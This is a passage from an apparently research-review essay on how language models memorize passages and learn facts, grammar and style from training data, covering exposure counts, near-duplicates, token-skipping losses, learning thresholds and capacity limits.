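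Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, inserted much longer passages, of 8,192 tokens each, from out-of-copyright books. They assigned 500 passages to each repetition count, from 1 to 128, and trained on 84 billion tokens in total. Given a 500-token opening, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average Rouge-L score for the next 500 tokens of 0.19 after eight exposures, barely above the level for unrelated text, and 0.89 after 64. Given an opening of only 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times.

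For models of this size and corpora of around 100 billion tokens, word-for-word memorization takes between ten and a hundred exposures. The transition is much more abrupt than Carlini's line. Both results can hold if some passages need more copies than others, because averaging across passages would hide the sudden transitions, as it can for facts.

Even a hundred exposures do not guarantee that a model can recite a passage. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each inserted sequence with unrelated book text, so the repeated passage began deep inside the sequence. Rouge-L stayed at 0.18 even after 128 exposures. The 8-billion-parameter model had still learned something about these passages, because its perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it treats as plausible at each step, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128. When the passages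 came at the start of their sequences, perplexity fell to 1.01. The models seem to use the first tokens of a sequence as a cue for recall, and the unrelated text had replaced those tokens.

### The part played by general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that when a model appears to recite a passage it saw only once in training, the appearance is nearly always misleading. They examined the rarest passages that Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data, could recite. More than half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were number sequences or similar patterns, and some had more copies in the training data that the search had missed because their spacing or punctuation differed. In some cases, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could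 already produce it.

A direct test had the same result. Huang and colleagues resumed training from a saved snapshot and inserted new passages once each. At best, with batches of 128 sequences, the model could then reproduce an average of 12 tokens in a row. The original training used batches of 1,024, in which a single passage has even less influence.

They also found that better language models memorize more from the same exposure. Later snapshots of a model reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced more after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. Shuffling the words of a passage usually made it harder to memorize. This suggests that models don't store passages under unusual strings of tokens, since shuffled passages are full of such strings and should then have been easier to memorize.

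A further experiment suggests why ordinary text is easier to memorize. While a model was reciting a passage, Huang and colleagues replaced parts of its internal representation of the opening with representations from unrelated text. This changed some of the recited tokens. The tokens that stayed the same were ones the model could supply by ordinary prediction, as any competent model can add "of" after "in front". A model therefore has to store only the parts of a passage that it would not have predicted anyway. The better it predicts language in general, the less it has to store, so no single number of repetitions applies to all models and texts.

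This overlap also makes memorized text hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested several methods for making a model forget a passage. The methods often left the passage recoverable and made the model worse at other text.

### Near-duplicates

Counts of exact duplicates leave out copies with small changes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a travel advertisement that appears in C4 in many versions, with different airports, countries and months. The largest cluster of near-duplicates they found in C4 had 250,933 documents.

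Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, altered some copies of each, and continued training four small models on text that included them. They measured how well a model's probabilities separated passages it had trained on from similar ones it had not, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. This gives each altered copy a value, ρ (rho), of 1 if it contributes as much as an exact copy and 0 if it contributes nothing.

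| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one altered copy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

This kind of memory depends mainly on wording. The values for paraphrases are surprisingly low, given that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements garbled its meaning. Among the paraphrases, those that shared more four-token runs with the original also contributed more.

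If these contributions simply add up, a passage's effective number of copies is:

effective copies = exact copies + ρ × near-duplicates

Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, an already deduplicated web corpus, for variants of 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies. They found an average of about 4,000 close variants per passage, each counting as at least 0.6 of an exact copy. The effective count would then be at least 3,400, more than three times the number of exact copies. This is a rough estimate because their experiments used far fewer copies. Passages with only a few exact copies probably also have fewer variants.

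The same problem affects the early curves. The first version of *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined the Pile, which Carlini and colleagues had used. Almost 30% of the duplicated passages had at least one near-duplicate that differed in four tokens or fewer, and one passage in ten had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Carlini's counts therefore understate exposure, by different amounts for different passages.

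Near-duplicates may also explain why deduplication did not reduce memorization of the most repeated passages. When Carlini and colleagues tested the models that Lee's team had trained on deduplicated data, memorization was lower for passages with up to about 100 copies in the original C4, but not for passages with more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication had missed many slightly different versions.

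### Apertus and the tokens it skipped

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe Apertus, a pair of Swiss open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To prevent memorization, the developers trained both with a version of the "Goldfish" loss, which leaves some tokens out:

loss = −Σ mᵢ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

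Here mᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other. A fixed rule determines whether to skip each token from the 50 tokens before it, so exact copies of a passage always skip the same tokens. However often the passage appears, training never corrects the model's predictions at those positions. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict those tokens from what it learned elsewhere, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of its output diverge from the passage.

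The developers inserted book passages between 1 and 128 times, much as Xu and colleagues had done. The table gives average Rouge-L scores for the 500 tokens after a 500-token opening.

| Exposures | Xu, 1B model | Xu, 8B model | Xu, 8B model, passage moved 4,000 tokens in | Apertus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
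| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Apertus showed essentially no verbatim memorization at any count, although we would normally expect a model of its size to memorize more. It is hard to compare directly with Xu's models because it trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many, and Wei and colleagues found that more surrounding text weakens memorization. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also did not train a model of the same size on the same text with the ordinary loss, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the skipped tokens.

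The failures give some evidence that skipping tokens reduced memorization. Leaving aside tables, lists and other repetitive text, the models largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 inserted passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear many times on the web, with different line breaks and spacing. A small difference in the preceding 50 tokens changes which tokens the rule skips, so a model can learn from one version of a passage the tokens skipped in another. But the famous works also appeared far more often than the other passages, which could explain some of the difference.

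Random-insertion experiments show that extra copies increase memorization under ordinary training, because each copy is another chance to correct the model's predictions. A copy adds little if training on it skips the crucial corrections. The number of documents can therefore stand in for the number of corrections only if the training procedure treats all documents alike.

### Rewording a fact and rewording a passage

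In natural data, memorization of passages and recall of facts both rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of times the passage or fact appears. The slopes are hard to compare because the tests and models differ. Passages and facts differ more in how much paraphrases help. A paraphrase helps a model memorize a passage perhaps a fifth as much as an exact copy does, but it may help a model learn a fact more than a copy would.

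Wei and colleagues tested this with their invented biographies. After training on 16 exact copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. They then trained another model on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition counts, this model recovered more details from the name alone because its recall depended less on the surrounding text.

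Varied wording doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on paraphrased exam questions with their answers, but it failed to answer the original questions. The simple details attached to a name in a biography may be easier to carry over to new wording.

Documents about a passage do little to help a model memorize it. Wei and colleagues expected excerpts from popular books to be easier to memorize, because the web has more discussion of those books. They found no noticeable difference for the smaller model and only a slight one for the larger. Reviews can teach a model who wrote a novel, but they rarely contain sentences from it.

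Examples of a disposition share even less wording than reworded biographies do. Two replies that flatter a user, one about a poem and one about a tax return, may not have a single phrase in common. If such examples reinforce each other in training, something other than shared wording must be the cause, and a search for duplicated text would miss the connection.

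## Why does a model need to meet a fact many times?

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from her name, her job or other people's birthdays. A language model therefore has to store each birthday separately, and it learns each one mostly from text about that person. Grammar is much easier to learn, because nearly every sentence in a corpus gives practice in the same rules.

In information theory, the size of a fact is the number of bits needed to record it. A date drawn at random from 28 days, 12 months and 200 years is one of 67,200 possibilities, so recording it takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. Because the date is random, a model needs those 16 bits however well it predicts language.

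### Invented people

Researchers can rarely tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, or whether the model could have guessed it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing 100,000 people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. It then wrote six-sentence biographies, using about 50 templates for each sentence. After pretraining a model on the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

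A model trained on one biography per person could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Larger models that saw each biography up to 1,350 times also failed. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the model was trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal representations at various points in a biography. After the model trained on single biographies, the classifier could identify a person's employer about 2% of the time from earlier points in the text, and 99.5% of the time from the point just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person, so a question containing only the person's name didn't give it enough information to recall the employer.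 After the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts near the start, before the text had stated any of them.

Varied wording matters less if pretraining includes questions about the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though the training data had only one biography of each person.

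Whether a model can answer questions about a person also depends on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data. Accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names. In a version with more realistic biographies, ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

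### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used the same kind of biographies to measure storage. Each person has about 47.6 bits of information besides the name: 16 for the birth date, 1 for the pronoun and between 6 and 9 for each of the other random facts. The place of work adds nothing, since the employer determines it. From a model's loss on these facts, they calculated a lower bound on how much it had stored:

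capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, and about 1 bit after 100. A model with 100 million parameters could thus store the facts about roughly four million of these people after 1,000 exposures each, or two million after 100.

These figures describe models trained on as much as they can hold, so 1,000 exposures is not the minimum for learning a fact. The exposures also don't have to repeat the same text. Models stored slightly more from reworded biographies than from a fixed wording repeated 1,000 times, probably because they didn't use capacity to memorize the exact sentences.

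Exposures became a much worse guide when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in other text. They kept 100 exposures per person but filled seven eighths of the training tokens with biographies drawn from another 100 million people, too many for most of them to appear even once. The amount the model stored about the original people fell by a factor of 20. Extra training recovered most of the loss:

| Exposures per original person | Other text in training | Capacity ratio, compared with 100 exposures and no other text |
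|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7/8, from 100 million people | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 7/8, from 100 million people | 3 times lower |
| 1,000 | 7/8, from 100 million people | 1.3 times lower |
| 100 | 7/8, from 1,000 people | Unchanged |

In the last row, the original people had the same number of exposures, share of the text and average gap between exposures as in the first row. Only the content of the other text differed, and that removed the whole loss, so dilution alone can't explain the loss.

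### Learning and forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns facts with each exposure. They resumed the training of OLMo from saved snapshots and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and others ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of sentences about each subject.

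The probability a model gave a fact jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next. It was higher after ten exposures than after one, because each gain added to what remained of the earlier ones. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. Later snapshots gained no more per exposure than earlier ones, so a model does not seem to get better at learning facts as pretraining goes on.

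The decline was fast at first and then slowed. After the last exposure, it roughly followed this formula:

fraction of the gain lost between t₁ and t₂ = a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are amounts of training since the gain peaked. For identical passages and a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training, a was about 0.25, so each tenfold increase in training since the peak removed about a quarter of the gain. Identical passages gave larger gains than reworded ones, but those gains usually faded a little faster, and the two ended up at a similar level.

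If the line continues, the whole gain disappears after about 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues conclude that if exposures to a fact are further apart than this "learnability threshold", the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. This would explain why models do so badly on rare facts.

The idea is plausible, but the exact threshold is doubtful. The experiment followed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so the estimate relies on extending the trend more than tenfold. Chang and colleagues fit forgetting with a logarithmic formula, which reaches zero. They call it a power law, but a true power law would only approach zero, leaving a little for the next exposure to build on. The estimate fell from about 100 billion tokens to about 3 billion when they used batches one sixteenth of the size. They also measured probabilities,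 not whether the model could produce the fact in an answer.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that a small model trained from scratch on biographies learned in three phases. It first quickly learned the general distribution of the answers, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about any individual. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau.

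The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves the exposures per person in a given amount of training, so the model seems to need a roughly fixed number of exposures per person before it learns anything about individuals.

During the plateau, the model develops the connections it needs for recall. Attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions in a text, has to link the name to the place where the model predicts the fact. Until that link exists, errors in predicting a birthplace mostly adjust the wrong parts of the network. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model that used the attention patterns of a trained one. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

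The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as long as the imbalance was not too extreme. The model could develop its recall machinery on the people who appeared often and then use it for the rare ones, which may be part of why the celebrities helped in the earlier experiment. OLMo had presumably developed this machinery long before Chang and colleagues inserted their passages, which would explain why it gained from the first exposure.

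Zucchet and colleagues also studied what causes forgetting. When they fine-tuned a trained model on facts about new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, and a simple network with no attention showed the same collapse, so the new facts probably overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, where models store many of their facts.

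Overwriting would explain the last row of the table. The model keeps making large errors on text that keeps introducing unfamiliar people, and the corrections disturb what it has stored. If the text is always about the same 1,000 people, the model soon makes almost no errors, so further training on it changes the model little.

### A critical share of the training text

If forgetting can cancel learning, there should be a rate of exposure below which more training doesn't help. The most direct evidence for such a threshold comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, by Xinran Gu and three colleagues. They trained models with 70 million parameters on web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people, and varied the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. A program reworded each biography and shuffled its sentences every time it appeared,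 so lack of variety can't explain any failure to learn the biographies.

| Share of biographies | Total training tokens | Approximate exposures per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 billion | 200 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 512 billion | 3,000 | Near zero |
| 25% | 32 billion | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 32 billion | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 32 billion | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 400 | 40.4% |
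| 45% | 32 billion | 450 | 58.1% |

When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model could recall almost nothing about anyone, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. At a 40% share, a model of the same size answered 40% of questions correctly after only about 400 exposures to each biography. Guessing would score 0.44%.

Between these shares, training longer helps, but the number of steps needed rises steeply as the share falls. Above a 40% share, the number of steps the model needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to 1/share. At lower shares, it grew exponentially or faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares would predict.

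Larger models show the same jump. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million people stayed near zero accuracy at shares up to 30% and reached about 80% at 40%. Gu and colleagues repeated the 32-billion-token runs in the table with three random seeds and got similar results, but they could not repeat every experiment because of the cost.

The threshold applies to how often each fact comes up per token of training, rather than to the overall share of biographies. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues held that share at 20% and varied the number of people. The 410-million-parameter model scored 39.8% when the biographies covered 720,000 people and 1.2% when they covered 800,000, because with 11% more people, each person appeared slightly less often.

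### Why a model might ignore facts it has room for

The 70-million-parameter model had room for the biographies. The 320,000 people amount to roughly 15 million bits, well below what a model of that size should be able to store at 2 bits per parameter. Gu and colleagues argue that the web text takes up the room instead. They compare a fully trained model to someone packing a knapsack with the items that are worth most for their weight. The weight is capacity and the worth is the reduction in total loss:

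total loss = r × (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

Here r is the share of biographies. Let p be how often a particular fact comes up within the biography text. Each bit of capacity used for that fact then lowers the total loss by r × p. A bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − r) × g(M), where g(M) is the improvement on web text from one more bit when the model already uses M bits for it. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if:

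r × p > (1 − r) × g(M)

The first bits of capacity a model uses for web text improve its predictions a lot, because they capture common words and basic grammar. A habit of style should also come well ahead of a birth date, since it helps on a great many tokens. Later bits capture less and less. A small model runs out of capacity while web text is still the better use of it, so it stores no biographies. A larger model reaches the point where one more refinement in predicting web text helps less than storing a birth date. All the biographies are about equally common and take about the same capacity to store, so they become worth storing at nearly the same point, which is why accuracy jumps.

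The account also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. Loss on web text typically falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. The gain from one more bit, g(M), is then proportional to M^(−α−1), so for a small share of biographies:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on their web text. This gives an exponent of 1.283, fairly close to the 1.15 they measured, which is quite a good result for a theory that derives the threshold for biographies from a curve for web text. The threshold also fell roughly as a power law with model size among released models such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2, though for these they had to use Wikipedia page views in place of true frequencies.

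The theory suggests that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more of them. In a test where real Wikipedia biographies made up 10% of the training data, training on a random half of them quadrupled the number of birth dates that the model learned. Adding very short versions of the biographies, with just a name, birth date and occupation, roughly tripled how often each fact appeared without increasing the biographies' share of the data. The model then learned 20 times as many birth dates.

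### Is it capacity or speed?

The knapsack account assumes that training has found the best use of the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with 100 million extra people suggests that real training can stop well short of that. Each extra person was far rarer than the original ones, so a model making the best use of its capacity would have stored the original people first. The model learned almost nothing about the extra people, yet it still stored 20 times less about the original ones, and more exposures recovered most of the loss. Slow learning explains these results better than a lack of capacity does.

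*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) offers a rival explanation of the critical share, based on speed. It proposes that progress on a new pattern starts very slowly, because several parts have to be in place before any of them is much use, while competing patterns keep undoing the progress. Below a critical concentration, progress is undone as fast as it is made, and learning effectively stops. In both explanations, the threshold depends on the mix of text, not the total number of exposures. Both effects could well operate at once. Both explanations also predict the 70-million-parameter model's failure after 3,000 exposures, so that result doesn't help decide between them.

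Thresholds also appear when models learn procedures. Gu and colleagues replaced some mathematical web pages with worked examples of how to calculate the slope of a line, and found sudden jumps in performance as the share of these examples or the model size increased. A model that had seen under 5% of the possible problems solved 60% of new ones, so it had learned the procedure and not just memorized answers.

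However, nobody can yet predict the threshold for rules of this general kind. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) proposed that a rule survives pretraining when the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for a competing surface habit. Before counting either kind of evidence, the researchers predicted which rules would do best. The predictions failed. The ratio of the two counts correlated with the outcome at +0.8 in one setting and −0.5 in two others. Each setting had only three or four usable families of rules, so this is weak evidence against the idea, but there is little evidence for it either.

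### Does the count still cause recall?

Training on documents about a fact causes a model to recall it. Kandpal and colleagues showed this by deleting such documents, and Wei and colleagues by inserting passages at random. But deleting all the documents about a fact reduces both their number and their frequency, or share of the corpus, to zero, and adding copies to a corpus of fixed size raises both. Within one corpus the two are proportional, so plotting recall against either gives a curve of the same shape. However, Wei and colleagues' models needed more copies in a larger corpus, as we would expect if frequency matters.

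A better version of the claim is that a model learns a fact if exposures come often enough, relative to the rest of its training, for it to gain more than it loses between them. How often is enough depends on the size of the model and on what else it is learning, and varied wording affects whether it can use the fact in an answer. Above the threshold, more exposures improve recall. Below it, thousands can achieve almost nothing. (Whether count or share matters for behaviours is a separate question.)

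Two rough estimates of the threshold for a 7-billion-parameter model differ by a factor of five, which is closer than one might expect given that both are long extrapolations. The 70-million-parameter models began to learn when each person appeared about once every 100 million tokens. If the threshold falls with size at the rate that Gu and colleagues measured, a model 100 times larger would need one exposure about every 20 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues' forgetting curves give one every 100 billion. In a training run of 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, the model would need about 300 evenly spaced exposures by the first estimate and 60 by the second. In a run of 300 billion tokens, it would need 15 by the first and 3 by the second.

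## How does a model learn grammar, register and style that no document states?

A formal letter in English tends to open with "Dear Sir or Madam", use "enquire" rather than "ask" and end with "Yours faithfully". A language model can learn these habits without an etiquette manual that describes them. When a letter in the training data follows "I am writing to" with "enquire", training raises the probability of "enquire" after similar openings. Other letters do the same for "regarding" and "at your earliest convenience". These adjustments add up because the manner stays the same from letter to letter, while the adjustments caused by names, dates and complaints mostly have nothing in common because those details vary.

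This is diffuse exposure: a very large number of documents each contribute a little, and none of them has to describe the pattern.

### A fact and a habit of style compared

Under the knapsack rule, a model with limited capacity should store whatever lowers its total loss most per bit of storage. This gives a rough idea of how much diffuse exposure is worth. Suppose a minor poet was born in one of 1,024 towns. Recording which one takes 10 bits, and if 100 documents mention the birthplace, knowing it saves the model at most 10 bits in each. Suppose a stylistic regularity also takes 10 bits to store, but saves half a bit in each of 100 million documents.

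| What the model stores | Size | Documents | Saving per document | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poet's birthplace | 10 bits | 100 | At most 10 bits | At most 1,000 bits |
| A habit of a common register | 10 bits | 100 million | 0.5 bits | 50 million bits |
| A habit of one columnist | 10 bits | 200 | 0.5 bits | 100 bits |

For the same capacity, learning the common habit saves at least 50,000 times as much as learning the poet's birthplace. Deleting 1,000 of the habit's documents would reduce the saving by 0.001%, while deleting the poet's 100 documents would leave no reason to store his birthplace. But a style isn't automatically easy to learn. The columnist's habit saves less than the birthplace because few documents show it.

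The example leaves out a lot. Ten bits is surely too little for a habit of register, because the model also has to recognise which documents are formal letters, though even at 10,000 bits the habit would save 50 times as much per stored bit as the fact. Patterns also overlap, so a second habit that helps predict the same words saves less than it would alone. The calculation describes the best use of capacity, not how fast training reaches it.

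For dispositions, the bigger omission is that the reduction in loss from learning a pattern doesn't determine whether the pattern becomes the model's default. It measures how useful the pattern is for predicting the corpus. For example, a model lowers its loss by predicting formal language in formal letters, but one that has learned this perfectly may still write casually everywhere else.

### General patterns come early

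Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, turn similar reasoning into a theory of the order in which models learn. They treat training as compression of the corpus. In their simplified world, each sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a grammatical form. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing with the corpus, and most of it is rare. For an ideal learner, the loss above the unavoidable minimum is then at most roughly:

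excess loss per sentence ≈ K / N^(1−d) + S / N

N is the number of training sentences, and K and S are constants for knowledge and syntax. The number d lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when more of the knowledge is rare. If d is 0.5, a hundred times as much text cuts the syntax term to a hundredth and the knowledge term only to a tenth.

Pan and colleagues tested the theory on invented biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others. The loss first fell on all the biographies, which they attribute to the model learning the sentence forms. It then fell further on the common biographies, and later on the rarer ones. The theory's conclusion is partly built into its assumption that grammar stays fixed while knowledge grows. That assumption is reasonable for English syntax but less so for style, since new websites and authors keep adding ways of writing, most of them as rare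 as the columnist's.

Older measurements on real text found the same order. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. It tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people, and increasing the training text to 30 billion words added only 6 points. On a test of facts, most of the learning curves rose fastest after 100 million words, and many showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

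Some grammatical rules took more training text to learn than others. The models learned agreement, such as "the boy eats" and not "the boy eat", almost entirely between 1 and 10 million words. Questions like "what did the lion devour", where a word at the start fills a gap later on, took up to 100 million words. The models never properly learned some subtle rules about quantifiers. Chang and Bergen (2023) likewise conclude in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies, that models learn syntax fairly robustly and early but do worse on complex or infrequent cases.

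These results show that a model needs less text to learn grammar than to learn facts, but not necessarily fewer exposures. At 20 words per sentence, 10 million words contain half a million sentences, and most of them give some practice in agreement. Few facts come up that often in any corpus. Zhang's two tests also differ in difficulty, since choosing the better of two sentences is easier than producing a missing name.

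Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed learning more closely, using more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. The models spanned three architectures and ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In all of them, predictions first came to match the overall frequency of words, so common words got high probability whatever the context. Predictions then moved towards the frequencies of two-word sequences, then of progressively longer ones up to five words, the longest the researchers tested.

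At the peak of the first phase, three simple quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's word probabilities: a word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and the similarity of its meaning to the context. The figure later fell, most of all for large models, but never below half. Larger models' probabilities also moved further from simple word frequency.

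Word frequencies are about as diffuse as a pattern can be, because every document contributes to them and hardly any changes them noticeably. They are also part of register, since formal and casual writing use different words. However, Michaelov and colleagues did not measure register or style, and they tested two of their architectures only in small models trained on about 2 billion tokens. Most of the evidence on diffuse learning concerns grammar, where researchers can construct a right and a wrong sentence, so applying it to style is an analogy, though a fairly natural one.

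### Learning a rare construction from related ones

A better test of whether models need few examples to learn general patterns is to remove every example of a rare one from the training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* with phrases like "a beautiful five days". The construction is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. It occurred 2,448 times in their 100-million-word corpus, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

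They trained small models on the full corpus and on a version without the construction, adding other text to keep the length the same. A test item counted as correct if the model ranked the correct phrase above each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without any detected examples scored 47%.

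The search may have missed a few examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested how much those could matter. They put 300 phrases with scrambled word order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", into the training text, and the models learned almost nothing from them. Even models that saw the scrambled order in place of all 2,448 originals scored only 37% on it. The same models scored about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen. Evidently, the rest of English helps models learn the word order of "a beautiful five days" but not the scrambled order.

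Misra and Mahowald then looked for the source of that support by removing other material as well:

- Phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", occurred about 63,000 times. Removing this kind of material made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average.
- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do. Removing enough text to make the two equally common also had a large effect.
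- Phrases like "the beautiful five days" occurred about 16,000 times. Removing them made almost no difference, although they look the most similar.

Removing a large random set of other text did less damage than the first two removals. The effects were also smaller when the construction itself was in the training data, so direct examples can partly substitute for related ones.

This makes it much harder to say which documents are relevant than it is for facts. A search for constructions like "a beautiful five days" would find the 2,448 direct examples, but a model trained without them would still have most of its ability. Much of the remaining evidence is in sentences that don't contain the construction, and the sentences a person would probably suspect first turned out not to matter.

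Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions were related. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given training sentence counted slightly more. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on a small model's preference for the correct form. They then took the 60,000 most influential sentences for each pattern. The median share containing the pattern itself was 5.7%, and the highest was 34.1%.

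An influence score is only an estimate, so Dai and colleagues also retrained models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the pattern. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than it did when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern mostly affected that pattern, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on another pattern by 0.3.

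Dai and colleagues classed some sentences as indirect evidence when most people would call them ordinary examples of the rule. For instance, one of the 15 patterns is that "this" goes with "sketch" and "these" with "sketches". They counted a sentence about competing with "those products" as indirect evidence for this pattern because "products" was not on the test's list of nouns. The largest drops also tended to be in patterns that the models had barely learned to begin with.

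*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that models rely on direct examples. The researchers trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, after removing every sentence in which a program found one of four grammatical patterns. For three of the four, accuracy fell to about chance or below in the models trained on the most text. On one of these, the rule that "anymore" needs a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore", accuracy fell from 86% to 54% (guessing would score 50%). With less training text, the drop was only about half as large, so experiments with small corpora may understate how much a well-trained model relies on direct examples.

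The choice of pattern probably explains much of the disagreement. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that seemed to depend on particular examples, and several of these involve a small set of words, such as "anymore" or "himself". The way "anymore" behaves is close to being a fact about that word, so other sentences do little to help a model learn it. "A beautiful five days" combines common parts in an unusual way, so sentences containing those parts can help. A general habit such as politeness seems more like "a beautiful five days", because it draws on many other habits. A fixed phrase that marks a style may be more like "anymore".

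Sindlinger and colleagues also removed the sentences that supported facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by only 3 to 4 points. The drop was small partly because the models got few of the facts right in the first place, so it doesn't show that facts depend less on direct examples than grammar does. The model trained on Wikipedia got about 660 of 3,221 facts right, and its counterpart trained without the supporting sentences missed 261 of those, or 40%. The counterpart also got about 160 other facts right, which kept the net drop small. It got some of these right by chance and others because the removal had also made tempting wrong answers less likely.

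### Many occurrences or many settings?

Linguists count a pattern in two ways. Token frequency is how often it occurs, where a "token" is one occurrence, not the unit of text that a model reads. Type frequency is the number of different words or settings it occurs in. The ending "-th" has a high token frequency, because "truth" and "health" are common words, but a low type frequency, because few words have it. The ending "-ness" has a high type frequency, because it attaches to thousands of adjectives. English speakers readily make new words with "-ness" and almost never with "-th".

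A model can therefore learn a pattern's existing words well without being ready to extend the pattern to new ones. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) illustrates this with a computational model of word comprehension. The model learned a pattern's words better when the pattern had more occurrences per word (rank correlation 0.83). Its accuracy over all occurrences was highest for patterns that don't extend to new words.

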